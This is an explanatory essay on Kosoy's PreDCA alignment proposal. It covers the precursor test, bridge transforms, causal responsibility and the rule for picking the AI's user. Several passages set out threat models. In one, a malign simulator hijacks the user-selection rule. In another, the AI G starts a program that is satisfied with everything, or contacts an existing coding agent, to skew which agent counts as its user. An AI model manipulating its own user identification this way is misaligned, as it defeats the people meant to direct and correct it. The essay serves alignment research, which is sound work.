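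The objection also affects G, because the precursor test has to establish that G is absent. Ana passed the test when G faced two questions, because her refusal showed only that at least one answer would be bad. Suppose instead that G would face a single question, and Ana would build it only if she worked out that the answer would be good. Her refusal is then compatible only with the bad answer. That settles G's output, so the theory counts G as running even though no machine exists, and Ana fails the test. She can therefore base her decision on a rough forecast of G and still pass, but not on an exact one. If she simulates G in full before deciding against it, the theory treats the simulation as G, so her refusal comes too late to prevent it.

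### The 2025 bridge transform

The smaller sets that pass the 2022 definition caused a problem beyond the lamp example. Because they always pass, every hypothesis allows that the universe is running every program. If extra computations could ever count as a loss, an agent that plans for the worst case would have to plan for that possibility. Kosoy and Appel's original theory therefore required that an agent never prefer fewer computations to more, a condition called the monotonicity principle.

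Kosoy illustrates the principle with a selfish agent whose only possible experiences are being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent must value having both experiences at least as much as having only one, and having one at least as much as having neither. Applied to everything, the principle makes the destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome, and adding another world can never make things worse. People can easily imagine fates worse than death, so the principle is a serious obstacle for an AI that must represent a human's wishes. Kosoy called this conflict the strongest objection to the theory.

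A 2025 reformulation, with mathematics by Kosoy, removes the principle. It keeps the old definition under the name "liberal bridge transform" and adds a "conservative" one. The conservative transform starts from the liberal one and keeps only the distributions whose sets α can't be made larger. It then applies the same swaps of computational results as before, and adds mixtures and lower-probability versions to make the result a valid hypothesis again. On the unwired lamp hypothesis, this keeps α = {0, 1} and removes α = {1}. A hypothesis can now rule out that a program is running, and an agent can prefer a world where it isn't running. Applying the conservative transform to the computational part of its own output leaves that part unchanged.

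The precursor test carries over to the new definition, which fixes a problem in the 2022 version. Taken literally, that version would never pass anyone, because the liberal transform never rules out that a program is running, so even after Ben cuts the power, it allows that G is running. The table avoids this by always using the largest sets, which the conservative transform does automatically, so Ana, Ben and Cy get the same results as before. The inconsistent counterfactual in Θ′ remains, because it arises when one imposes a policy on the hypothesis, before the bridge transform is applied.

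The new definition also loses a property that might be useful in a proof about precursors. Narrowing a hypothesis never creates new possibilities under the liberal transform, but it can under the conservative one. Suppose a hypothesis has only one physical history and allows either 1 or 2 as the result of some computation. Then α is {1, 2}, and the computation isn't running. If we narrow the hypothesis to the result 1, α becomes {1}, and the computation counts as running although nothing physical has changed. Imposing a policy on H narrows Θ in the same way. It does no harm if this makes H count as running, since H had to be running to be a candidate. But if H's choice is logically connected to one of G's answers, imposing the choice could fix that answer too. G would then count as running in the one scenario that was supposed to lack it, and the test would miss H.

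## Which agents pass the 2022 test, and which humans fail it

In the example with Ana, Ben and Cy, everyone had two options. Real people have countless options, and a person is a precursor if even one of their policies would have kept the AI from ever running. Suppose Ana is the lead engineer in the room with the terminal, and we apply the test to twelve candidates around her. We assume that the hypothesis describes our world correctly and leaves open what the candidate does, which avoids the inconsistent counterfactual that made the test miss Ana. We also assume that other people respond to the candidate as they really would.

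| Candidate | Verdict | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended user, present before launch | Passes | Could have unplugged the computer | Kosoy |
| Ana, the lead engineer | Passes | Could have refused to build the AI | Kosoy |
| Ana's grandmother | Passes | Could have had no children | Kosoy |
| A stranger able to sabotage the project | Passes | Could have destroyed the computer | Kosoy |
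| The company | Passes if it counts as an agent | Could have cancelled the project | Inference |
| Ana's dog | Passes | Could have injured Ana before she started | Kosoy for animals in general, inference for this dog |
| Evolution | Passes if it counts as an agent | Could have produced no engineers | Inference |
| A compiler | Passes if it counts as an agent and its output is open | Could have produced a broken program | Inference |
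| An AI coding agent | Passes | Could have written different code | Kosoy for earlier AIs in general, inference for this one |
| An earlier model whose outputs trained the new one | Passes if the AI's program includes what it learned in training | Different outputs would have produced a different program | Inference |
| The AI itself | Excluded | The definition covers only other agents | Kosoy |
| A customer who first meets the AI after launch | Usually passes if already an adult at launch, fails if born later | Only people alive before launch could have interfered | Inference |

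The verdicts credited to Kosoy come from brief remarks rather than worked examples. Kosoy informally describes precursors as agents that could have prevented the AI from being turned on, which covers the stranger. Kosoy also treats the user as a precursor, expects the search to find animals and earlier AIs, and says the humans on the list might include anyone who ever lived, and maybe some hominids. The inferences apply the definition to cases Kosoy doesn't discuss.

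### Policies that work by luck

The customer usually passes because the test doesn't require an agent to have any reason for following a policy. Suppose she is a florist in another city who had never heard of the project. One policy available to her is to go to the right building on the right evening, enter through a door that a guard has left open, and walk up to the computer with a hammer. She would need extraordinary luck to choose this policy, but it exists, so she passes. Nearly every adult who lived within reach of the project passes in the same way.

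The humans who fail are those who had no such policy. Some lived too far away or were too ill to interfere, and others didn't exist yet. If the AI stays in service for twenty years, it will have adult users who were born after it started. They all fail the test, even though the company may want the AI to serve them. A huge number of people who have nothing to do with the AI pass.

The agent also only has to prevent G, which is one particular program, and this is much easier than preventing the project from producing any AI. A colleague who could have talked Ana into changing one rule in the code could have prevented G, because a slightly different program would have run instead. Changing how the AI responds to a single possible history would be enough, but renaming a variable wouldn't, because Kosoy treats programs that we know to be functionally equivalent as the same.

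For an AI made by training a neural network, G might include billions of numbers learned from the training data. Anyone who wrote a web page in that data then passes, since different words would have given slightly different numbers. An earlier model whose outputs went into the data passes for the same reason. If G is only the learning algorithm, and the training data are things it observes after it starts, neither passes on this ground. Kosoy's theory fits this narrower reading better, because its AI starts with knowledge of its own source code and learns the rest from observation. With today's models, engineers would more naturally call the trained network the AI. The designers would have to decide what G includes before they could say which agents pass.

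Some of the non-human candidates might never reach the test, because the AI has to recognise them as agents first. A company's decisions come from its staff, so a hypothesis that fixes how the staff behave leaves no room to impose a different policy on the company. Evolution has no obvious inputs and outputs to swap. A compiler has both, but the AI may understand it so well that logic alone settles its output. Imposing a different output would then be inconsistent, as it was for Ana when the hypothesis fixed her choice. An AI coding agent is much harder to predict, so its output is less likely to be settled in this way. Unfortunately, this means the test most reliably detects tools that behave in complicated ways, which are also the tools most easily confused with people.

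Kosoy excludes the AI by defining precursors as other agents, but G would fail the test even without that restriction. Imposing a policy on G fixes G's outputs, and the bridge transform counts a program as running if the hypothesis fixes its outputs. G therefore counts as running under every policy imposed on it, including policies that would have led Ana not to build it.

### Being able to prevent something and causing it

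Philosophers have studied similar patterns. In David Lewis's *Causation* (1973), one event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other, and chains of such dependence link causes to their effects. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern call the version without chains naive. They illustrate the problem with an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's throw, a backup cause, would have shattered the bottle instead, so the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, although she obviously caused it.

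A backup cause for the AI could be a rival team that has a copy of G and will start it next week if Ana's team doesn't. Ana's refusal would only delay G by a week, so by the naive standard her decision didn't cause G to run. She still passes Kosoy's test, because it covers all her possible policies, not just doing nothing. She could have refused to build G and deleted the rival team's copy. Likewise, Suzy could have held on to her rock and grabbed Billy's arm.

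This solution works only if the hypothesis describes Ana's options in enough detail. Suppose Ana and her colleague Dee can each either build G or not, and Ben can cut the power or leave it on. G runs if Ana or Dee builds it and Ben leaves the power on. Ana fails the test because, even if she refuses, G still runs when Dee builds it and Ben leaves the power on. Dee fails for the same reason. Ben passes because G can't run if he cuts the power. Ana would also pass if the hypothesis gave her another option, such as locking Dee out of the building.

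Even with detailed options, the test can't tell Suzy from Billy. Billy could have knocked Suzy's rock out of the air, so he passes too, and so does the rival team, which could have sabotaged Ana's. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause, which Chockler and Halpern restate, separates them. It has three conditions:

- The cause and the effect both really happened.
- There is some way of setting other facts so that the effect depends on the cause. With those facts set that way and the cause in place, the effect must still happen, even if we hold any of the steps between them as they really were.
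- The cause contains nothing superfluous, such as Suzy sneezing while she throws.

Suzy meets the second condition because, if we suppose that Billy doesn't throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on her throw. For it to depend on Billy's throw, we have to suppose that Suzy doesn't throw. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle, and if we keep that fact fixed, his throw doesn't shatter it. By the same reasoning, Ana's team caused G to run and the rival team didn't, because the rival never started its copy.

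So an AI could use Halpern and Pearl's definition to exclude idle rivals, but not the stranger, because G's running depends on her having left the computer alone. Philosophers have long disputed whether such omissions are causes. If a gardener breaks a promise to water some plants, they die because of it, but they would also have lived if the Queen had watered them. Lewis came to accept that omissions like the Queen's are causes, though not ones that anybody would bother to mention. Helen Beebee denies that omissions are causes at all. Chockler and Halpern discuss an example in which a child pokes a gun's trigger and kills his father, and they allow that the father's failure to leave the safety catch on might also be a cause.

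Kosoy's test is even more permissive than Lewis's position, since it admits everyone who could have prevented G by acting or by refraining. Beebee's position would exclude the stranger and Ben, who only failed to intervene. But it would also exclude a user whose only involvement was an unused veto over the launch, while keeping Ana's grandmother, who had children, and the coding agent, which wrote code.

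Another approach is to take account of what is normal. People's judgements about causes depend on what is typical, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that reflects this. Strangers rarely break into laboratories, so a rule that ignored abnormal interventions could drop the stranger and the florist. It would keep the grandmother, because having no children is not unusual. The AI would also need to know what is normal for people, which depends partly on the human norms it is still trying to learn.

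### Ranking precursors by responsibility

If too many agents pass, the AI could rank them and serve the one at the top. Chockler and Halpern offer a candidate measure. The degree of responsibility of A for an outcome is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on A. If A isn't a cause at all, its degree is 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single vote changed the result, but if five voters had switched sides, each of the remaining six would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, each of the six winning voters would have had a degree of 1. In a 1,001–0 win, each voter's degree is 1/501.

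This would be a bad way to choose a user. Suppose eleven managers vote unanimously to launch the AI, and the intended user is one of them. Her degree of responsibility is 1/6. Ben's is 1, because he could have stopped the project alone by cutting the power, and so is the stranger's if we count omissions. The grandmother also scores 1. The measure gives the top score to everyone who could have stopped the project alone, which has very little bearing on whom the AI ought to serve and leaves a huge number of people tied for first.

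The numbers also depend on which variables the model includes. In a model that records only who threw, Suzy's degree of responsibility for the broken bottle is 1/2. If the model also records whose rock hit, her degree rises to 1, because we can then hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit. Chockler and Halpern point out that this contingency may be unreasonable, because it has Billy throw at the bottle and miss when he is supposed to be perfectly accurate. Ruling it out returns Suzy's degree to 1/2. People can argue about which model best fits a simple story, but an AI that has learned its own model of the world would need a rule for choosing the variables, and the ranking could change with that rule.

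Their second measure, the degree of blame, looks more promising. It averages an agent's responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before acting.

 

In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10 each.

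Applied to G, blame would put Ana near the top, because she knew what her work would lead to. The florist and the grandmother would score close to zero, since neither knew that an AI depended on what they did. This is an improvement over responsibility, but it requires the AI to work out what every candidate believed, and it still doesn't separate the user from the engineers. A coding agent with access to the project plans might also score as high as Ana.

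### When the same program runs somewhere else

The opposite problem arises when G also runs elsewhere, so nobody can prevent it. Soto criticised the theory for having no well-defined way to count how many times a universe runs a given program. The test therefore concerns whether G runs at all, not whether a particular copy does.

Suppose the company sells G, and 1,000 customers each start a copy. If any one of them hadn't, G would still have run on the other 999 machines. Being able to prevent their own copy therefore doesn't make a customer a precursor, even if it's the only copy they ever use. Ana still passes, because all the copies come from her work. If two teams that couldn't affect each other had written the same program, nobody on either team would pass, and the AI would have no human precursors whose wishes it could follow.

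Two teams are very unlikely to write the same long program by chance, but in a large enough universe, unlikely things happen somewhere. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics raises a similar concern, because it holds that the universe keeps splitting into branches with different outcomes. If G runs in some branch that Ana can't reach, it might seem that she can never prevent G from running.

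The test changes Ana's policy rather than a single action. Her policy is a property of the program her brain runs, so imposing "never build G" changes what she does wherever that program runs, including in every branch that contains her and every distant duplicate of her. The only copies of G left are those that arose without her, through another author or by accident.

Gergely Szűcs's *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) models an agent as a policy plus a memory tape. At each step, the agent measures its environment, writes the result on the tape and acts. For each policy, the Born rule of ordinary quantum mechanics gives the probabilities for any one possible measurement of the agent and environment together. The hypothesis doesn't specify how the results of different measurements are correlated or which policy the agent follows. Szűcs then applies the bridge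 transform to find out which versions of the agent exist, each of which has seen a different series of results.

More than one version of the agent can exist. Szűcs gives an example with a single qubit, the smallest quantum system, in which the theory doesn't allow one to assume that there is only one version. But Kosoy says in a comment on the article that only some branches are instantiated, according to a well-defined probability distribution.

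Szűcs also proves bounds that connect this to ordinary quantum probabilities. Because a hypothesis is a set of distributions, an event can have a range of probabilities, and Szűcs works with the highest one. The highest probability that no version of the agent experiences a series of observations is close to 1 if the series is very unlikely under the Born rule, and close to 0 if it is very likely. Szűcs studies the probability that a version is absent because the highest probability that it is present is always 1, since one can always add a copy of the agent to the description of the physical world. This same feature of the 2022 bridge transform is why no one could ever pass the literal precursor test.

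If a similar result held for how an AI comes to exist, Ana would probably be safe from other branches. Once she follows "never build G", the remaining ways for G to arise are extremely unlikely, so the highest probability that G is absent should be close to 1. But it wouldn't be exactly 1, and the precursor test requires that G not run at all. A usable version would need to accept a probability of absence above some threshold, which the designers would have to choose.

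This is an extrapolation, because Szűcs starts with the agent already in place and leaves out who built it. A more realistic model would need what the article calls a "theory of origin", an account of how the agent arises in the universe. Nobody had formalised one when the article appeared. Kosoy adds that someone still needs to recheck the results for the newer version of the theory.

### Sorting people from everything else

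Even when the test works perfectly, it gives the AI a long list that mixes people, animals, software and perhaps companies. In Kosoy's 2022 design, the AI then sorts them into benign, malign and irrelevant precursors. Humans should come out as benign, and the AI follows some combination of their wishes. Ordinary non-human agents in the AI's past, such as dogs and coding tools, should come out as irrelevant, and the AI ignores them. Malign precursors are agents running a simulation designed to mislead the AI. If the AI finds one in a hypothesis, it discards the whole hypothesis.

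Kosoy's first outline used a cruder rule that discarded any hypothesis containing a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. Taken literally, this rule could make the AI discard the true description of the world if the search recognised the company or evolution as an agent, since neither belongs to any of the three groups. The class of irrelevant precursors fixes this in theory, but only if the classifier can tell a company from a malign simulator, even though both may be capable, non-human and interested in how the AI turns out.

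If the classifier puts a coding agent among the humans, the AI also pursues the agent's apparent goals. The AI ignores the person it was built for if the classifier puts the user among the irrelevant precursors. Even if the classifier makes no mistakes, the user shares the benign class with Ana, the grandmother, the stranger and many dead people. Kosoy suggests combining their utility functions, or letting hypotheses vote on the AI's policy, weighted by their prior probabilities. Neither method gives the user priority, so Kosoy added a rule that picks the precursor nearest to the AI.

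Kosoy suggested that the classifier could use the measure of goal-directedness g, measures of how much computing power an agent uses, a very rough model of the human brain based on neuroscience, and whatever we know about other AIs. But Kosoy listed the feasibility of a good enough classifier among the proposal's main weaknesses and had no concrete plan for building one, because it would need knowledge from outside computer science. Soto doubted that a model of human cognition would help much, because it would have to be very precise to catch malign agents that resemble humans, and it could describe only the computations in a brain, not its physical properties. Kosoy came to think that such a model was unnecessary after developing the rule based on nearness.

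*Finding Goals in the World Model*, which draws on PreDCA, relies on a classifier even more heavily. It replaces the precursor test with a recognition program that gives each possible policy a probability of being the operator's. The design infers the operator's goals from those policies.

This makes small errors by the classifier dangerous. Suppose it gives a chess program only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the operator, but the program scores 20 bits higher than the user on g − K(U). Those 20 bits multiply the program's weight by about a million, so it ends up with around 1,000 times the user's weight. *Finding Goals in the World Model* suggests a partial remedy: letting the weight rise with g only up to a point and then fall, because people are intelligent but far from perfect. This would penalise a nearly flawless chess player, but it would do less about an agent that is roughly as fallible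 as a person.

According to the proposal, its classifier might have to be very robust, but PreDCA's search for agents causally responsible for the AI would reduce the classifier's work. That seems right, but the reduction is smaller than it might appear, because the causal test still admits evolution, if evolution counts as an agent, and perhaps the heating controller in the server room, which could have overheated the machines. We can't tell from the researchers' toy implementation how well a classifier would handle such cases, because it used very small sets of policies and goals and an agent already separated from its environment.

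### AI tools as precursors

"Previously created AIs", which might have sounded like a minor category in 2022, now include the tools that write most of the code at some leading AI companies. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, Fortune (2026) reported in June. By September, Claude wrote over 90% of contributions, according to a securities filing described in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

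As Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues, the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how much of the work AI has taken over, partly because the share depends on whether one counts things like single-use scripts. The exact share matters even less for the precursor test, because a coding agent passes if it wrote a single line that could have changed G, whether AI wrote 5% of the code or 90%. The figures do establish that a new model from one of these companies will almost certainly have AI precursors, and that they will have done much of the same work as its human precursors.

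Anthropic's automated Claude reviewer passes the test in an especially direct way. It checks every proposed change to the company's code before the change can merge, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Unless people would have overruled it, the reviewer could have stopped G by rejecting the changes G needed, which gave it something close to a veto, like Ben's at the fuse box.

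The classifier has to put all these systems in the irrelevant class, and their abilities make that harder. The Next Web reports that, according to Anthropic's staff, Claude's code is now about as good as code written by people. A classifier based only on programming skill would therefore have little evidence to distinguish Claude from a person. A fuller comparison might still distinguish them, because a person's policy covers far more than programming.

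The designers also have the complete program of any model they trained, which they don't have for any person, and the bridge transform works with programs. The AI could therefore check each precursor against a list of known models and mark the matches as irrelevant, without any theory of how machines differ from humans. This is probably the best use of Kosoy's suggestion to draw on information about other AIs. The check would miss a model that the team used over the internet without access to its program, and it would miss a known model if a hypothesis got the model's details slightly wrong.

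People may also become less involved in building new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which could eventually lead to a system that designs and develops its own successor. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that each new version of Claude might then come from the version before it, with no human involvement. Humans would still pass the precursor test, because the people who built the earlier version, or could have shut it down, could have prevented everything that came after it. But they would pass in the same way as Ana's grandmother does, by having been able to stop something further back that led to the AI.

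## 2022 and 2023: picking the agent closest to the AI

The precursor test puts the user on a list with Ana, her grandmother, the florist and perhaps a coding agent. Later in 2022, Kosoy added a second rule, which measures how close each precursor is to the AI and picks the nearest. Closeness depends on delay and lost information, not physical distance. Someone who reads everything the AI prints and replies within a second is much closer to it than someone in the next office who hears about the output a week later.

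### How much one agent learns about another's action

To find out whether the AI's actions reach another agent, Kosoy considers a counterfactual in which the AI acts at random at some moment. The measure of contact is the mutual information between that action and what the other agent then observes, meaning the number of bits that knowing one tells you about the other. For actions a and observations o, it is

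I = Σ p(a, o) log₂ [p(a, o) / (p(a) p(o))],

where p(a, o) is the probability that a and o occur together, p(a) and p(o) are their separate probabilities, and the sum covers every pair that can occur.

Suppose the AI shows one of 256 equally likely symbols, which takes 8 bits to specify, and the user reads it correctly. Each of the 256 possible pairs then has a probability of 1/256, so the expression in square brackets is 1/256 divided by 1/65,536, or 256. The logarithm of 256 is 8, so the user receives 8 bits. A passer-by sees only whether the symbol is red or blue, which are equally likely. The expression in brackets is now 2, and its logarithm is 1, so the passer-by receives 1 bit. If the user looked at the screen only half the time, they would receive 4 bits on average.

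The action has to be random because a predictable one carries no information. A user learns nothing from a screen that always shows "ready". Randomness also rules out matches that don't come from influence. An analyst in another city might read the same news feed as the AI and draw the same conclusions, so her notes would match its output even though neither influenced the other. If the AI's output is random, her notes no longer match it, and the mutual information falls to zero. The AI doesn't have to print random symbols, because it works out what would happen if it did, separately within each hypothesis.

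The formula needs a definite probability for each pair, but a hypothesis in Kosoy's theory doesn't always supply one. If it leaves open whether the user looks at the screen, the mutual information could be anywhere from 0 to 8 bits, and the designers have to decide which end of the range to use. Using the lowest value might give the user 0 bits. Using the highest would give 8 bits to anyone who could have walked in and read the screen. A hypothesis that settled people's choices would make closeness easier to measure, but the precursor test works best when those choices are left open.

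### A round trip from the AI and back

Kosoy uses this measurement to define two regions of the world's history. The AI's causal future begins when the AI starts, and contains every moment at which another agent's observations carry information about what the AI has done. The AI's causal past ends at some later time t, and contains every moment at which another agent's actions carry information to the AI by t. One finds the causal past by making the other agent act at random and looking at what the AI observes. Kosoy calls both regions cones, by analogy with light cones, although the flow of information, rather than the speed of light, sets their limits.

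An agent is in the overlap of the two regions if it can learn something about the AI's action and respond in time for the AI to notice by t. When t is very small, no agent can do this. As t grows, nearby agents enter the overlap before remote ones. To a first approximation, the user is the first precursor to enter it.

Suppose the AI in the room with the terminal shows its first symbol at time zero. The user reads it and presses a key, which the AI registers after 1 second. The passer-by sees the colour and then walks into the camera's view. A manager later reads a transcript and sends a comment. A logging program on the computer also receives each symbol, saves it to a file and sends back a confirmation.

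| Candidate | Bits received about the symbol | Smallest t |
|---|---|---|
| Logging program | 8 | 0.002 seconds |
| User | 8 | 1 second |
| Passer-by | 1 | 3 seconds |
| Manager | 8 | 1 hour |
| Ana's grandmother, who died before the launch | 0 | Never |

The rule easily handles the humans who made the list of precursors so long. The dead never observe anything the AI does, so they never enter the overlap. The florist enters it only if she hears about the AI and does something it can detect, which might take months. Among the people in the table, the user comes first.

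### Why the logging program wins

The logging program's round trip is 500 times faster than the user's. If the AI wouldn't have started without a "ready" message from the program, and the hypothesis leaves the program's output open, then the program is also a precursor and the rule picks it as the user. The amount of information doesn't distinguish them, because both receive all 8 bits. Software that runs beside the AI will almost always respond faster than a person, so this is likely to happen on any ordinary computer.

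The AI therefore has to exclude the program before it compares distances, and the obvious way to do this is with the measure of agency. Whether this works depends on which random policies the program is compared with. Suppose the program's apparent goal is for the saved symbol to match the displayed one. If we draw policies evenly from all the ways of assigning one of 256 outputs to each of 256 inputs, only one in 2 to the power of 2,048 copies every symbol correctly, so the program's g is 2,048 bits. If its goal takes 20 bits to describe, its score is 2,028, which would make it look like a very strong agent.

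The result is very different if the random policies favour short programs, because a program that copies its input is one of the simplest there is. If that program takes 20 bits to write, about one random policy in a million will copy every symbol, so g is about 20 and the score is about zero. The measure in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* behaves this way. Kosoy interprets a policy's score as roughly the number of bits in its description that contribute to its agency, so a program with a very short description can't score highly.

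This excludes small programs but not large ones. Suppose the team runs a monitoring model that reads each of the AI's outputs and decides within 50 milliseconds whether to let it through. The model has a long description and may pursue its goal skilfully. A minimum score high enough to exclude it might also exclude the user, because people have complicated goals and make mistakes. In the 2022 design, the classifier would have to recognise the monitoring model as an irrelevant precursor. Kosoy expected the second rule to reduce some of the demands on the classifier. It does for distant humans, but the agents closest to an AI are mostly other machines, which are the hardest to classify.

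### What a camera misses

The user gets much more complete information about the AI's actions than the AI gets about the user's. The user can see every symbol on the screen, but the AI's sensors can't measure every nerve signal that leaves the user's brain. Suppose those signals count as the user's actions, and one second of them takes a million bits to record. The camera and keyboard might pick up 50 of those bits. A rule that required nearly complete information in both directions would reject the user and accept the logging program, because the program's whole reply reaches the AI.

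Picking the smallest t ignores how much information gets through, which avoids this problem but causes another. Suppose Ana's dog is lying beside the desk. When the screen brightens, the dog lifts its head, and the camera records the movement half a second before the user presses a key. The dog has learned only 1 bit about the symbol, but it completes the round trip first. Since the dog is also a precursor, the rule picks it unless the measure of agency or the classifier excludes it.

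Kosoy solves this by holding t constant and comparing information instead. The designers choose a t at which they expect only the user to be in the overlap. The AI then selects the agent that stays in the overlap at the highest information requirement. In effect, each agent's score is the amount of information it receives or the amount it returns, whichever is smaller.

Suppose t is 2 seconds. The user receives 8 bits and returns 50, for a score of 8. The dog receives 1 bit and returns perhaps 20, for a score of 1. The passer-by hasn't completed the round trip. The user now beats the dog easily, and the bits the camera missed don't lower the user's score, because the requirement is an amount, not a proportion. The logging program still receives 8 bits and returns 8, so it ties with the user, and the AI still needs the measure of agency to remove it.

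A longer t would give the AI more evidence about who is paying attention. Over 100 symbols, the user would receive 800 bits, and a passer-by who stayed and saw only the colours would receive 100. But the manager who reads the transcript also receives 800 bits. Only the delay distinguishes her from the user, so t has to end before her comments arrive. The designers must set t using what they know about the room and who has access to the AI's output.

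### Why the user must still come before the AI

Without the precursor test, G could use its first few milliseconds to start D, the program that is satisfied with everything, and connect D directly to G. D would receive every output and return every reply almost instantly. If D were complex enough to count as an agent, it would be closer to G than any person could be.

Kosoy therefore applies the second rule only to precursors, which excludes D because its existence depends on G's policy. The restriction matters more here than for the first rule because measuring closeness does change what G does, so agents that exist only because of G could show up in the measurement.

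The restriction doesn't stop G from moving existing precursors closer. A coding agent that helped build G might still be running on the network, and G could contact it before the user had read the first symbol. A small t limits the opportunities for this, and nothing G does after t can change the result. But a fast AI can do a lot in 2 seconds, so the team would probably want to keep G disconnected from everything except the terminal until t.

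### A tight loop in a room with one person

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* restates the rule in 2023 without using cones or bits. The terminal and camera create a short, tight causal loop between the user and the AI during the AI's early history, and no other agent has such a loop with the AI.

The 2023 version uses a notion of causation between computations, in which the results of some computations control whether others run and what inputs they receive. Kosoy treats a program running on a different input as a different computation. When a person sees a K on the screen, that person's program is running on an input that contains a K, and if the AI shows an M instead, the world runs a different computation. The same notion of causation therefore covers both of Kosoy's rules. A precursor's choices can determine whether G runs at all, and the choices of the person at the terminal determine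 which inputs G runs on.

Since the loop has to exist early on, the rule's choice depends on who interacts with the AI first, which in an ordinary project would be an engineer. If Ana starts G, checks that it responds and then calls in the user, the rule will pick Ana. For an AI made by training a neural network, the designers also have to decide when its history begins. During training, a program receives each of the network's outputs and returns a score, perhaps millions of times before any person sees one. The loop with that program is both earlier and tighter than the loop with the user, so the designers would have to define G as the finished network and count from the moment they switch it on.

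Kosoy warns in a footnote that the designers need to set the minimum level of agency correctly and make sure the room contains no other agents, or they risk "the AI version of 'The Fly'". In that film, a scientist tests a teleporter on himself without noticing a fly has got in with him, and the machine combines the two. The room includes anything with a fast connection to the AI, so the team would have to check for monitoring models and remote screens as well as people and pets.

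### A threshold instead of a single winner

In November 2022, Soto asked Kosoy whether a simulator could exploit the second rule. The question was based on malign simulation hypotheses, in which the AI is inside a simulation designed to mislead it. The simulator could read the AI's output before the simulated user did, perhaps by slowing the simulation down, and could reply through tiny changes in what the AI perceives. Its causal loop with the AI would be tighter than the user's, so a rule that picks the closest agent would pick the simulator.

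Kosoy replied that the rule should count every agent within some threshold as a user, not just the closest one, and that the AI should discard any hypothesis with more than one user or none. Suppose the threshold is 2 seconds, the simulator's round trip takes 0.1 seconds and the user's takes 1 second. Both fall within the threshold, so the AI discards the hypothesis and the simulator gains nothing.

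Soto then suggested that the simulator might push the user beyond the threshold and remain as the only candidate. Kosoy answered that the simulation has to match what the AI sees, or the evidence will refute it. The AI sees itself responding to a person who is responding to it, so the simulation has to compute that loop. Soto pointed out that the AI isn't certain of every detail, and the simulator could add small delays where the AI can't check, such as inside the user's brain. Kosoy replied that the information would then take a little longer to arrive, but the user would still be within the threshold.

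This seems right if the threshold leaves a wide enough margin. With a threshold of 2 seconds, the simulator would have to add more than a second to a reply that the AI has timed. But a higher threshold is also more likely to include a second agent in the real world. At 4 seconds, it would include the passer-by if a single bit were enough to count. The designers would be safest with a large gap between the user's response time and the next agent's, and the size of that gap again depends on how they arrange the room.

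Kosoy was more concerned that the simulation might contain only a rough copy of the user, detailed enough to pass for the user on camera but too crude to register as an agent. The simulator would then be the only agent within the threshold, and the AI would keep the hypothesis and serve the simulator. Kosoy suggested defining "coarse-grained" agents and letting them be candidates. Any copy good enough to pass for the user might also turn out to be an agent with similar goals, in which case the AI would find two users and discard the hypothesis as before. Soto accepted that the threshold causes trouble only when the user is coarse.

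Kosoy returned to the problem in 2023 and was unsure whether a rough copy could fool the AI at all, since the AI would have to be unable to tell it from the real person. If a rough copy could fool the AI, the search for agents could use a lower standard that accepts rough copies. But simple programs and animals near the terminal would be more likely to meet that standard, so the AI could find too many users in the real world.

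The close loop may also help the AI form the right beliefs. Kosoy conjectures that two agents of the kind described by infra-Bayesian physicalism will reach similar beliefs if they live in the same universe, start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence. For example, if simulators want to reproduce Alice's point of view, and Alice watches Bob closely, they have to simulate Bob too, so Bob should take the possibility of being in that simulation as seriously as Alice does. If the same holds for an AI and its user, the AI shouldn't become convinced of a simulation that the user would have no reason to believe in. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and Kosoy says it is unclear whether a human is the right kind of agent. In 2022, Kosoy also noted that the result might require the two agents to have similar utility functions. That could make the argument circular, because the design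 is supposed to give the AI the user's utility function.

### When the true world has two users

The discard rule can also remove the true hypothesis when more than one person qualifies as the user. Suppose the user and a colleague are sitting side by side when G starts. Both read every symbol and reply within a second. They are equally close by any measure of delay or information, so no threshold can include one without the other.

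After observing them for a while, G gives 90% of its weight to the true hypothesis. It splits the rest between two false hypotheses in which G is in a simulation. In one, the simulation reproduces the user in full, but the colleague is a rough copy that doesn't qualify as an agent, and the simulator is too far away to count. In the other, both people are rough copies and the simulator is the only close agent.

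| Hypothesis | Weight before discarding | Users found | Share of the remaining weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true world | 90% | User and colleague | Discarded |
| Only the colleague is a rough copy | 6% | User | 60% |
| Both are rough copies | 4% | Simulator | 40% |

G had almost the right beliefs, but it now plans using only the false hypotheses. The simulator's share of the weight has risen from 4% to 40%. Even the better of the two remaining hypotheses is dangerous. It has the right user, but the colleague in it isn't a person, so the user's wish that the colleague not be harmed gives G little reason to protect them.

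More evidence won't correct this, because G discarded the true hypothesis for a reason other than poor fit with the evidence. Further observations can only shift weight among the remaining hypotheses, towards those that most closely resemble the real world while containing exactly one user.

G would discard the true hypothesis in the same way if the true world had no user within the threshold. For example, the user might respond too slowly because they are out of the room when G starts, or because they use a screen reader that takes 4 seconds to read out a symbol and its description.

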